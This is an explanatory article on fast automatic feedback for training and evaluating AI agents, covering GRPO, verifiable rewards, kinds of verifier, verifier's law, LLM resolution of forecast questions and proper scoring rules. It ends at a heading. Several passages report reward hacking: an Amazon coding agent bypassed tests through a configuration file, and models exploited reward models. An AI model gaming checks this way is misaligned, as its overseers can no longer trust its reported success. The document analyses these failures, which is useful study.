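# Fast feedback signals for training and evaluating AI agents

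## The feedback loop: attempts, outcomes, rewards and updates

A fast feedback signal is a measure of success that a computer can produce soon after an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts, without a person grading the result. Developers use these signals to train and evaluate AI agents. An agent here is a language model that acts over several steps with tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a search engine. The signal can come from a test suite that passes within seconds, a user who still has the agent's edit in place an hour later, or a weather service that publishes tomorrow's temperature.

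Coding agents are the plainest example of this loop, and *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon runs. The agent receives a written report of a problem in a program, a copy of the program's code from a fixed point in its history, and a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment with the right software installed. It runs commands and edits files over many turns. When it stops, the training software extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch to a clean copy of the code in a second sandbox, and runs tests there. The test result becomes a number used to adjust the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. The adjusted model then makes further attempts. In two weeks of October 2026, Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 such training runs.

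The problem report, the code and the sandbox make up the task, and one complete attempt at it is a rollout. Resolution is the act of determining the outcome, and also the moment when that happens. The verifier, here the test suite, is the program that determines the outcome and returns a verdict. The reward is the number that the trainer computes from the verdict, and the update is the change to the weights. In the simplest design, the reward has two values. The coding stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model after pretraining, gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass on the final code and 0 otherwise, with no partial credit for sensible intermediate steps.

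Acting, resolving and updating can take very different amounts of time. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) timed 7,680 rollouts of a coding agent. Acting took 2,308 seconds on average, about 38 minutes. The feedback delay, from the end of a rollout to the arrival of its reward, was 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the verifier. In *T2SPO* (2026), an agent learned to shop in WebShop, a simulated online store. An average training step took 380 seconds. Generating rollouts took 172 of those seconds and changing the weights took 85, with most of the rest going to the calculations in between.

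Checking outcomes quickly does not by itself make the loop fast. In the household-task simulations of *Selective Rollout* (2026), acting took about 95% of the elapsed time, so a faster verifier would have saved almost none. Checking can still take a substantial share of the time when the tests are heavy. In the training steps that Yan and colleagues traced, running tests took 8–11% of the time with one test suite per attempt and 38% with two. Many systems reduce waiting by training asynchronously, which means the learner updates the model from finished attempts while other attempts continue. As a result, some of the attempts it learns from come from a slightly older version of the model.

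The loop is slower, though still short, when the outcome depends on people's behaviour. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, treats users' responses to its coding model Composer as outcomes. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, and that collecting the responses, updating the weights, checking the new version and releasing it takes about five hours.

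### How a reward changes the policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the outcomes of its own attempts, without being told the right action. The system tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards and less likely to repeat those that led to low ones.

Learning changes the agent's policy, which is its current way of choosing actions. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before drawing one. A shell command or a code edit is a sequence of tokens drawn this way. The policy is therefore a very large set of probabilities determined by the model's weights, and learning shifts those probabilities.

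The raw reward is a poor guide to how far the weights should shift. The agent can learn little from passing a task it already solves nine times in ten, but more from passing one it almost always fails. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, usually the average reward of comparable rollouts, and call the difference the advantage. For each token in a rollout, the update moves the weights in the direction that raises that token's probability, and multiplies the move by the advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the noise from the updates without changing their average direction.

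For some years the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), obtained its baseline from a second neural network, often about as large as the model itself, which had to learn to predict rewards. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek dispensed with it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's own average as the baseline. If G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

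Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean of the G rewards and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix one bug four times, and only its first and last attempts pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The advantage is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for a passing attempt and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for a failing one. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones. A success has a stronger effect on the update when successes are rarer. If only the first attempt had passed, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the advantage would be about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure.

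Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the agent opened an irrelevant file before finding a correct fix, the update reinforces that step too. Training separates useful steps from irrelevant ones only gradually, by comparing many attempts. GRPO also keeps each update small. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1, GRPO removes the incentive to change that probability further. It also applies a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference version of the model.

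If all four attempts pass, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, the mean is 1, and every difference from the mean is zero. The differences are also zero if all four fail. In both cases, the agent learns nothing about the task from the group. *RePO* (2025) links this loss of signal to tasks that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, all G attempts in a group have the same outcome with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For groups of eight, the size that Amazon uses, that is under 1% when p is 0.5, about 43% when p is 0.9 and about 92% when p is 0.99. The formula is symmetric, so a success rate of 1% wastes the same share of groups as a rate of 99%.

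When each attempt takes half an hour, a useless group wastes at least that long before anyone can tell it was useless. The *Rufus-Air* recipe therefore removes tasks that the current policy solves reliably or never solves, and its coding stage trains on the roughly 4,000 that remain. Such a selection goes out of date as the agent improves.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward when the reward measures more than pass or fail. If four attempts all pass but one loses a hundredth of a point for untidy style, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0.99. The formula gives the same advantages as for 1, 1, 1, 0, so the small style penalty counts as much as a failure. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for leaving the division out.

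### From game scores to verifiable rewards

Researchers were working on the problem of delayed outcomes long before language models. Richard Sutton's temporal-difference learning, published in 1988, let a program learn before the final result was in by adjusting each prediction towards the one it made a moment later. A backgammon program, for example, can revise its estimate of a position after the next move instead of waiting for the end of the game. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned this way in the early 1990s, largely from games against itself, and reached the level of strong human players. In 2013, researchers at DeepMind trained neural networks to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen, with changes in the game's score as the reward. Games suit this kind of training because the score is exact and free, and a program can play as often as its designers like.

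Ordinary writing has no score, so language models first learned by imitation, usually through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers written by people or stronger models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that an agent could learn from people's comparisons of pairs of short clips of its behaviour. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict people's choices, and the agent trained on those predictions. OpenAI applied the method in 2022 to make its language models follow instructions. RLHF can train for qualities that no program can check, such as tact or clarity. But people rate slowly and disagree with each other, and the agent trains on predictions of their judgments, which may be wrong.

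When a task has a checkable answer, a verification function can supply the reward, so no reward model has to estimate it. The Allen Institute for AI named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024). RLVR keeps the RLHF training objective but replaces the reward model with the verification function v. The policy maximises v(x, y) − β·KL, where x is the task, y is the answer, KL measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. *Tulu 3* applied RLVR to mathematics and to instructions where a program can check compliance.

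DeepSeek then relied almost entirely on this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its researchers skipped imitation after pretraining and used simple rules to reward a correct final answer and a prescribed format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest whose answers are all whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million graded answers, too many for human raters to keep up with.

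The DeepSeek researchers argued against both older methods. They said that human demonstrations cost too much to collect, pass on human biases, and cap the model at the quality of its examples. They also said that reward models can be exploited during long training runs, and that retraining them complicates the process. But they used both methods in the released DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so they put back thousands of written examples and added reward models for general questions. They used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer exposure could lead the model to exploit them.

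Checked outcomes can also filter the examples a model learns to imitate. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 16,000 of an agent's rollouts and found no gain on any of three coding benchmarks. When they kept only the 4,000 rollouts that their verifier ranked highest, the success rate on one of the benchmarks, which covers several programming languages, rose from 41.3% to 47.7%. With 4,000 rollouts chosen at random, it reached 44.3%.

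RLVR removes the wait for a person to rate each attempt. It still depends on human judgement, because people choose the tasks and write the tests, but they do this once in advance, whereas a rater has to judge every comparison. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, therefore overstates the benefit when it credits RLVR with eliminating the subjectivity of human ratings.

R1-Zero answered self-contained questions without tools. Its 2026 successors, including Composer 2 and the agents in Amazon's runs, apply the same idea to long sequences of commands and edits. These systems still score each attempt at the end, and that score has to account for everything the agent did.

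### Changing an agent and measuring it

The same test result can be used in both training and evaluation. In training, it becomes a reward that is used to update the agent's weights. During evaluation the weights stay fixed, and the share of tasks passed estimates what the agent can do. Because the same verifier works for both, developers may be tempted to use the same tasks too.

Training can raise the score on its own tasks in any way that works, including memorizing particular fixes and learning the quirks of particular tests. A high score on those tasks afterwards may therefore reflect skill or memory, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone. Amazon's production runs trained on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 problem reports from open-source projects. Other developers use this set to report results. Yan and colleagues used 112 tasks that they had kept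 out of training to measure whether a change to the grading system had affected learning.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) takes its training tasks from one collection and uses three other sets for measurement. The first is a hundred tasks from SWE-bench Verified, chosen before reinforcement learning began and used to check progress every ten steps. The agent is then scored on the rest of that benchmark, minus three faulty tasks, and on a separate benchmark. The progress tasks need to be kept separate from the scoring tasks even though their rewards never update the weights. Researchers use the progress scores to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, and each such choice fits the agent slightly more closely to those tasks.

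Old public tasks can also appear in a model's pretraining data. Cursor's team notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory. Cursor builds its own benchmark from its engineers' coding sessions, and Jackson and colleagues test each new version of Composer on it before release.

Evaluating an agent on new tasks guards against memorization, but it offers little protection against a flaw shared by the training and evaluation verifiers. For example, an agent at Amazon used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. The same method would have worked on any unseen task with the same kind of grader, and the evaluation would have counted the result as progress.

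That agent exploited its signal by finding a way to earn the reward without fixing the program. A signal can also be wrong without being exploited. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates false positives, in which the verifier accepts a bad answer, from false negatives, in which it rejects a good one. Both occur in practice. Yan and colleagues found two tasks whose tests passed when the agent had changed nothing, and 15 of 500 reference fixes got different verdicts under different test conditions. A signal can also be late. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result, and many important outcomes take months. Finally, a signal can be unclear. The requests in Cursor's benchmark have a median length of 390 characters, and real requests like these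 often allow several sound designs, so a test written for one design may fail another that the user would have gladly accepted.

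## How outcomes are checked automatically

A verifier scores an agent's work from one piece of evidence, such as the last line of an answer, the result of a test or a price on a certain date, rather than from everything the agent did. The choice of evidence determines how soon the check is complete, how much it costs to run and which mistakes it misses.

### Six kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier compares the agent's final answer with a stored correct one. The program finds the answer in the agent's text, rewrites it in a standard form and checks whether the two match. This takes a few seconds at most on an ordinary processor, and most of the effort goes into preparing the answer key. Because the program checks only the answer, a correct one earns the same reward whether the reasoning behind it was sound or faulty.

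Automatic checkers can misjudge whether two answers match. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a rule-based checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672 to a probability problem, although it exactly equals the 448/15625 in the answer key. On 500 mathematics problems, that checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Rule-based checkers reject even more correct answers when answers have no fixed format. On a set of less structured questions, three of them accepted only 35–58% of the correct answers, according to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), although nearly everything they accepted was right.

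Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, looked for the causes of checker errors by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. In the two strictest, spaces and punctuation caused most of the rejections, and even a full stop after the answer could cause one. Another checker accepted wrong answers when the numbers were large. It tolerated a difference of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. Real models do not produce these variants at the same rates, so the percentages do not show how many rewards are wrong in training.

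Unit tests check code by running it. Comparing code to a stored answer is of little use, because many different programs can be correct. *SWE-World* (2026) defines the two lists that make up the usual test set. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. PASS_TO_PASS tests already pass and must keep passing, which catches fixes that break something else. The reward is 1 only if every test on both lists passes.

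*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) includes a task from DeepChem, a chemistry library. The bug is that a dataset still reports its old size after the user removes a row. The only FAIL_TO_PASS test builds a dataset of ten rows, deletes the first and checks that the reported size is nine. The reference fix adds one line. The PASS_TO_PASS list for this task is empty, so a patch that corrected the count but broke another part of the library would still earn the full reward.

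Tests usually finish within seconds or minutes, but getting the program running so that it can be tested takes more work. Zeng and colleagues list the steps: building a container image for each codebase, installing the right versions of other software, finding the relevant tests, and writing scripts to run them and read the results. Many private and older codebases have no usable tests. The test infrastructure can also fail during training. *SWE-Master* (2026) excludes every attempt whose container failed to start, since a reward of 0 would penalise the agent for a fault it didn't cause.

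Other tasks, such as cancelling an order or changing a setting, change a database or disk, and a script can check the final state. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the state that the correct actions would have produced. The check takes seconds, but it takes more work to build a sandbox that can be reset to the same starting point and to determine the correct final state for every task. A script that checks only the cancelled order will miss a second order that the agent cancelled by mistake. Comparing the whole database catches that error, but it does not show whether the agent read another customer's records.

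People who use a product judge its output as they work. They keep an edit, undo it, rewrite it or complain in their next message, as Composer's users do. Nobody has to write a test, and the tasks are real, but only a company with many active users can collect enough responses. The responses can also mislead. Users may keep code because they haven't noticed a security flaw that surfaces months later, or undo a good edit because they no longer want the feature.

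For a prediction, the outcome is an event in the world and the verifier is a published record of it, such as a weather service's temperature reading, a league's final score, or an exchange's closing price. Looking up a record takes very little time or compute, and a program can do thousands of lookups at once, so nearly all the delay is the wait for the event itself. The record doesn't show whether the forecast was reasonable when the agent made it. A 90% forecast of rain may have been reasonable even if the day stayed dry.

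A trading agent can be scored on its profit or loss. In a prediction market, a contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If an agent pays 40 cents for a contract on an event with a 50% chance, its expected profit is 10 cents, but half the time it loses the 40 cents and gets a negative score for a good purchase. Profit also depends on the size of the bet, fees and the prices available. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the M6 forecasting competition, which highlighted the difference between predicting well and making profitable decisions. Simulated trading avoids the risk of real losses, but it usually leaves out the effect of the agent's own orders on the price.

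| Verifier | What it observes | Time to a verdict | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer matching | The final answer | Up to a few seconds | An answer key | Faulty reasoning; correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Seconds to minutes | A working environment and good tests | Any behaviour without a test |
| Final-state inspection | Files, settings or database records | Seconds | A resettable sandbox and a check for each task | Actions that leave no trace in the inspected state |
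| User actions | Edits kept, undone or rewritten | Minutes to hours | A product with many users | Flaws that users do not notice |
| Published facts | A reported temperature, score or price | Hours to months, mostly waiting for the event | A reliable source and a precise question | Whether the forecast was reasonable beforehand |
| Profit or loss | The change in a position's value | Seconds to months | Capital at risk, or a realistic simulation | Whether skill or luck produced the result |

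### A training run with test-based rewards

Golubev and colleagues used unit tests to train an agent that fixes bugs over many steps. They started with the openly available model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 Python projects. They ran the tests 50 times and removed tasks with flaky tests, which give different results on the same code. They also removed tasks with unclear descriptions or very large fixes, which left 7,249 tasks.

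The original model solved only 11.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, mainly because it often wrote commands in a format that the software around it couldn't read. The researchers addressed this first, by fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. They had it attempt each training task ten times, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and left out the steps with badly formatted commands. This raised the score to 20.5%.

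Reinforcement learning followed, with ten attempts per task and a variant of GRPO called DAPO. The reward was the test result, 1 or 0, minus a penalty for long attempts. An attempt of fewer than ten steps had no penalty. For an attempt of n steps, with a maximum of N, the reward was

R = test result − (n − 10) / (N − 10)

N was 40 in the first stage, so a passing attempt earned 1 if it was short, 0.5 if it took 25 steps and 0 if it took all 40. A fix completed on the last permitted step therefore earned no more than a quick failure, but it was still worth finding because failing after 40 steps earned −1.

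The first stage brought the score to 35.7%. For the second stage, the researchers doubled the maximum number of steps and the amount of text the model could take in. They also cut the training set to 2,028 tasks by dropping the easiest ones and those the agent had never solved. The final score was 39.0%. The agent also improved on newer tasks that were not in the training set, from 14.5% to 35.0% on those from May and from 14.6% to 31.7% on those from June, so memorization alone cannot explain the gain.

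The second stage contributed less than the SWE-bench Verified scores suggest. It made almost no difference on the newer tasks, where the May score fell by 1.5 points and the June score rose by 0.5. The final agent gained 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers tested it with twice the text limit they had allowed after the first stage, which may explain some of the gain.

Golubev and colleagues warn against discarding attempts that reach the length limit, as other teams do to reduce noise. In their runs, the agent was often repeating itself in these attempts. If they are discarded, the agent gets no penalty for looping and may do it more often. A container that fails to start is different, because the agent did not cause the failure.

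These scores are now out of date. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with an eighth as many parameters, solved 59.6% of SWE-bench Verified before Zeng and colleagues trained it. The benchmark is also less trusted now. OpenAI dropped it because of memorized fixes, and Xin cites a 2026 audit by Rajan in which the tests for 28.5% of its tasks accepted incorrect patches. The rise from 11.4% to 39.0% still shows that a model can learn a long, interactive task from test results, though an unknown part of the rise may consist of wrong patches that weak tests accepted.

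### Verifier's law

Mathematics and coding, where much of this training has taken place, are both easy to check. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), turned the connection into a general claim. Some tasks, he notes, are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks are the reverse: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it works takes years. Verifier's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

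- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable: many solutions can be checked at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

A bug fix with good tests comes close to meeting the first four conditions. Programmers mostly agree on whether a bug is gone, the tests take seconds or minutes, and thousands of sandboxes can run in parallel. The noise depends on how much of the program's behaviour the tests cover. The bug fix does not meet the fifth condition, because a patch either passes or fails. Wei replies that averaging pass-or-fail rewards over many examples gives a continuous number. A trainer can use that average to rank two agents, but not to determine which of two failed patches came closer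 to working.

A forecast of tomorrow's highest temperature has an objective answer once the forecaster knows which station counts and how the reading is rounded. Its reward is continuous, since an error of one degree is better than an error of five. Feedback is slow because the forecast can't be checked before tomorrow. Thousands of forecasts can be checked at once, but a single weather front may determine the results for a whole region, so they provide less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. The wait for an outcome matters much less if a long archive of similar outcomes exists, and machine learning has done very well at this task. GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from nearly four decades of past weather, in which the next day's temperature was already on record.

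A five-year business plan does badly on every condition. Its backers may disagree about whether success means profit, growth or survival. The result takes five years, and each test needs a whole company. Events unrelated to the plan's quality, such as a recession or a competitor's collapse, can determine whether it succeeds. Profit is a continuous number, but it does not help to rank alternative plans, because the company can carry out only one.

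Wei's conditions separate the three tasks sensibly, but that does not make his claim a law. He gives no unit for verifiability or for ease of training, so nobody can check whether the two are proportional. Part of the claim is also true by definition, because he equates being able to verify solutions with being able to create an environment for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so it can only work on tasks where something can supply one. His prediction that AI will solve all solvable, easily checked tasks is hard to refute, since a defender can always say that an unsolved task is unsolvable or that AI will solve it later. Wei makes a bolder prediction about problems that meet all five conditions, which he expects AI to solve within the next few years.

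His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to check, which leaves little to compare the easily checked ones with.

An exact check is not always enough for an agent to learn a task, and it is not always necessary. Anyone with a computer can check the two prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but an agent that guesses will fail every time and learn nothing. The task meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, because a near miss scores no better than a wild guess. Language models learned to translate and summarise from examples and human preferences, without any exact check.

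Verifiability also depends on what information the trainer has. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a program supplied with tests, from problems that can be checked only with information the agent will not have when it is used. Without its answer key, a competition mathematics problem is almost as hard to check as to solve. Wei accepts this and describes answer keys and test cases as research done in advance. A task can therefore become verifiable when someone writes tests for it.

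Zeng and colleagues compared how well a model learns from better and worse verifiers. Their own verifier, Dockerless, is a language model that explores the codebase and compares a patch with a reference fix, without running anything. Given one correct and one incorrect patch for a SWE-bench Verified problem, it scores the correct one higher about 81% of the time, compared with about 67% for an older verifier from the DeepSWE project. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the 4,000 rollouts Dockerless ranked highest, then trained it further with each verifier and, separately, with real tests. Before this further training, the model scored 47.7% on the benchmark covering several programming languages. Afterward, it scored 47.3% with the DeepSWE verifier, 50.0% with Dockerless, and 51.3% with tests.

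The order was the same on the two other benchmarks, as the law would predict, but the differences were small. On SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless and real tests were 0.4 points apart, or two tasks out of 500. The agent trained on test results could also run the programs while it worked, so the agents differed in more than their reward. These results are consistent with the idea that better verification generally makes training easier, but they do not establish how much easier. Dockerless did nearly as well as tests despite being wrong far more often.

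### Questions about coming events

Every prediction needs a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a yes. Xu and colleagues define an event question by its target, resolution criterion and resolution date. Writing these by hand is slow, so developers have looked for ways to generate and resolve questions automatically.

The easiest way to check outcomes automatically is to generate the questions from templates. A program takes a sentence such as "Will the highest temperature at this station exceed this threshold on this date?" and fills in the blanks using a data source. It stores the station's identifier with the question, requests the reading from the same source once the date has passed, and compares it with the threshold. The same method works for share prices, match results and official statistics. No language model has to interpret anything, so mistakes come mainly from the source,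 for example when an agency later corrects a figure or stops publishing it. The method's weakness is that recurring data sources produce questions that are trivial or closely related to one another, as *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, had language-model agents write more varied questions. They started from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. One agent searched the web and suggested up to seven rough questions for each text, and another added exact criteria, producing 14,073 questions. Further agents then rated each question for quality, for ambiguity and for whether an agent could resolve it later. The researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499, about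 one in nine. These included whether the United States Food and Drug Administration would approve an eye drug by the end of 2025, and whether at least four major hurricanes would form in the Atlantic that season.

The questions were too varied to resolve from a single data source, so language models also resolved them. Resolving a question is easier than forecasting it because the resolver can read reports from after the event. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question separately. A fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, also answered the 131 questions on which they disagreed.

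An experienced forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the system had made four errors. Two answers were wrong, and the other two questions should have been annulled because the data needed to answer them did not exist. From this sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. These figures come from the system's own developers and rest on one person's check of 100 questions. Careful resolution by hand took 13 minutes per question, so checking the full set would take about 325 hours.

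The resolvers had the most trouble confirming that an event had not happened. If there had been an attack on Greenland, newspapers would have reported it, so a lack of reports is enough to show that there was none. But few newspapers would report that the US Treasury had added five names to a sanctions list, so a lack of reports proves little, and the agent has to search the official database. Many agents cannot fill in search forms or open content that loads only after a click. The Gemini agents also accepted weak evidence. When a question asked whether a government web page had listed new grants during a certain period, they answered after seeing a recent "last updated" date on the current page. Claude Opus 4.5 either retrieved archived copies of the page from that period or reported that it could not verify the answer.

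Agreement among several agents only partly protects against errors, since they can all make the same mistake. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured how often this happens. Three language models resolved 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, and Kota compared their answers with Kalshi's rulings. Their combined vote was right 83.4% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 82.4%. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77% of cases. Letting the models read each other's arguments and reconsider lowered accuracy to 76.1%, because models that had been right switched to wrong answers that other models had given confidently.

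Accuracy varied widely by subject. The vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions and 79.4% of political ones, but on only 58.0% of questions about companies. Always answering no would have been right on 59.0% of the whole set. The vote was right on 70.4% of the 27 climate and weather questions, which is poor for a subject with official readings. Each model had only the same ten or fewer search results to work from, whereas a template would have taken the reading directly from the weather service. That restriction probably also explains part of the gap between Kota's error rate of almost 17% and the 5% that Bosse and colleagues estimate. Kota's use of older models and Bosse and colleagues' removal of questions that looked hard to resolve probably contributed too.

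Accuracy also varied with the kind of question when Chainlink Labs, which builds data services for blockchains, had OpenAI's GPT-4o resolve 1,660 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the model was right on 99.7% of the sports questions but did poorly on questions about the order of two events or the number of times a speaker used a word. Kota puts the model's accuracy on politics and cryptocurrency at 84–85%. Answers that people proposed to the system Polymarket uses were right 98.2% of the time.

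Disputed questions are harder still. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 Polymarket questions whose outcomes users had contested. The models agreed with the final ruling in 71.4% to 89.6% of cases. The ruling is itself a vote, so a disagreement does not always mean that the model was wrong. When models tried to predict from a question's wording whether it would be disputed, the best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Screening questions for ambiguity, as Bosse and colleagues do, will therefore probably miss some that are later disputed.

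A developer can instead accept the models' verdicts on easy questions and send the rest to people. In Kota's data, the models were unanimous and confident on 47% of the questions, and on those they were right 97.9% of the time. The confidence cut-off comes from the same questions, so accuracy may be somewhat lower on new ones. Polymarket's system divides the work similarly. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless another person challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. People challenge only about 1.5% of answers, but those go to a vote that takes another two to four days.

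## Turning a resolved outcome into a reward

After a verifier determines the outcome, the trainer needs a formula to convert it into a numerical reward. Training favours whatever behaviour raises that reward, so two agents trained on the same outcomes with different formulas can behave differently. For example, rewarding an agent only for naming the likelier result doesn't train it to estimate how likely that result is.

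### Pass/fail and graded rewards

A pass/fail reward suits work that is useful only when it is complete, such as a bug fix, because the agent gets no credit for activity that doesn't complete the task. But the reward doesn't reflect how close a failed attempt came. A patch that passes nine of ten tests gets the same 0 as an empty patch. If every attempt in a group fails, the reward provides no learning signal for GRPO, which relies on differences in reward within the group.

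A graded reward, such as the fraction of tests passed, can rank failed attempts, so the agent can improve before its first full success. But the agent may also find easy partial credit. Suppose a task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test for the bug and 99 PASS_TO_PASS tests for the rest of the program. An agent that changes nothing passes 99 tests and scores 0.99. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks two other tests scores 0.98, so training would favour leaving the program alone.

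When the outcome is a quantity, the formula for the error determines which number the agent should give. Suppose tomorrow's highest temperature will be 10 degrees if a cold front arrives, which has probability 0.3, and 20 degrees otherwise. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best answer is 20. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the average, 17, even though that temperature will not occur. From either answer alone, the user can't learn that there are two possibilities. To convey that, the agent has to report probabilities, and the reward has to score them.

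### Scoring a probability

The simplest reward for a yes/no forecast is 1 if the agent's reported probability was on the right side of 0.5 and 0 if it was not. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. An agent that reports 0.51 earns 1 whenever the event happens, so its average reward is 0.7. An agent that reports 1.0 earns the same average. Because the reward is the same for every number above 0.5, the number an agent learns to report need not carry any information beyond yes or no.

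A reward equal to the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome encourages it to claim certainty. If an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the agent reports p, its average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 1.

A proper scoring rule avoids both problems, because the agent earns the most on average by reporting the probability it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Let q be the true probability, p the agent's report, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower Brier scores are better, so the reward is the negative:

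R = −(p − y)²

The event happens with probability q, and the reward is then −(1 − p)². It fails to happen with probability 1 − q, and the reward is then −p². The average reward is therefore

E[R] = −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The agent's report, p, appears only in the term −(p − q)². This term is zero when p equals the true probability, q, and negative otherwise, so the best report is q. The remaining term, −q(1 − q), comes from the event's uncertainty, which no forecaster can avoid. For an event with a probability of 0.7, this term is −0.21.

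Another proper rule is the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the outcome that occurred. The table shows the average reward for four reported probabilities when the true probability is 0.7.

| Reward | Report 0.51 | Report 0.7 | Report 0.9 | Report 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right side of 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Probability given to what happened | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
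| Negative Brier score | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Log score | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.76 | −∞ |

The two proper rules differ most near 0 and 1. If an event has a 2% chance and the agent reports 0, its average Brier score is only 0.0004 worse than with an honest report. The Brier score therefore does little to discourage an agent from rounding small chances down to zero. Under the log score, the same report has an infinite average penalty, because the event will sometimes happen.

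Training cannot use the log score's infinite penalty, so developers cap it. In *ALPHABET*, a study of how to train forecasting agents, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and they proved that the capped rule is no longer proper. If an event has a chance of 1 in 2,000, an agent scores slightly better on average by reporting 0 than by reporting the truth. The capped penalty is the same for both reports if the event happens, and reporting 0 scores slightly better if it doesn't.

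### Why GRPO's division distorts forecasts

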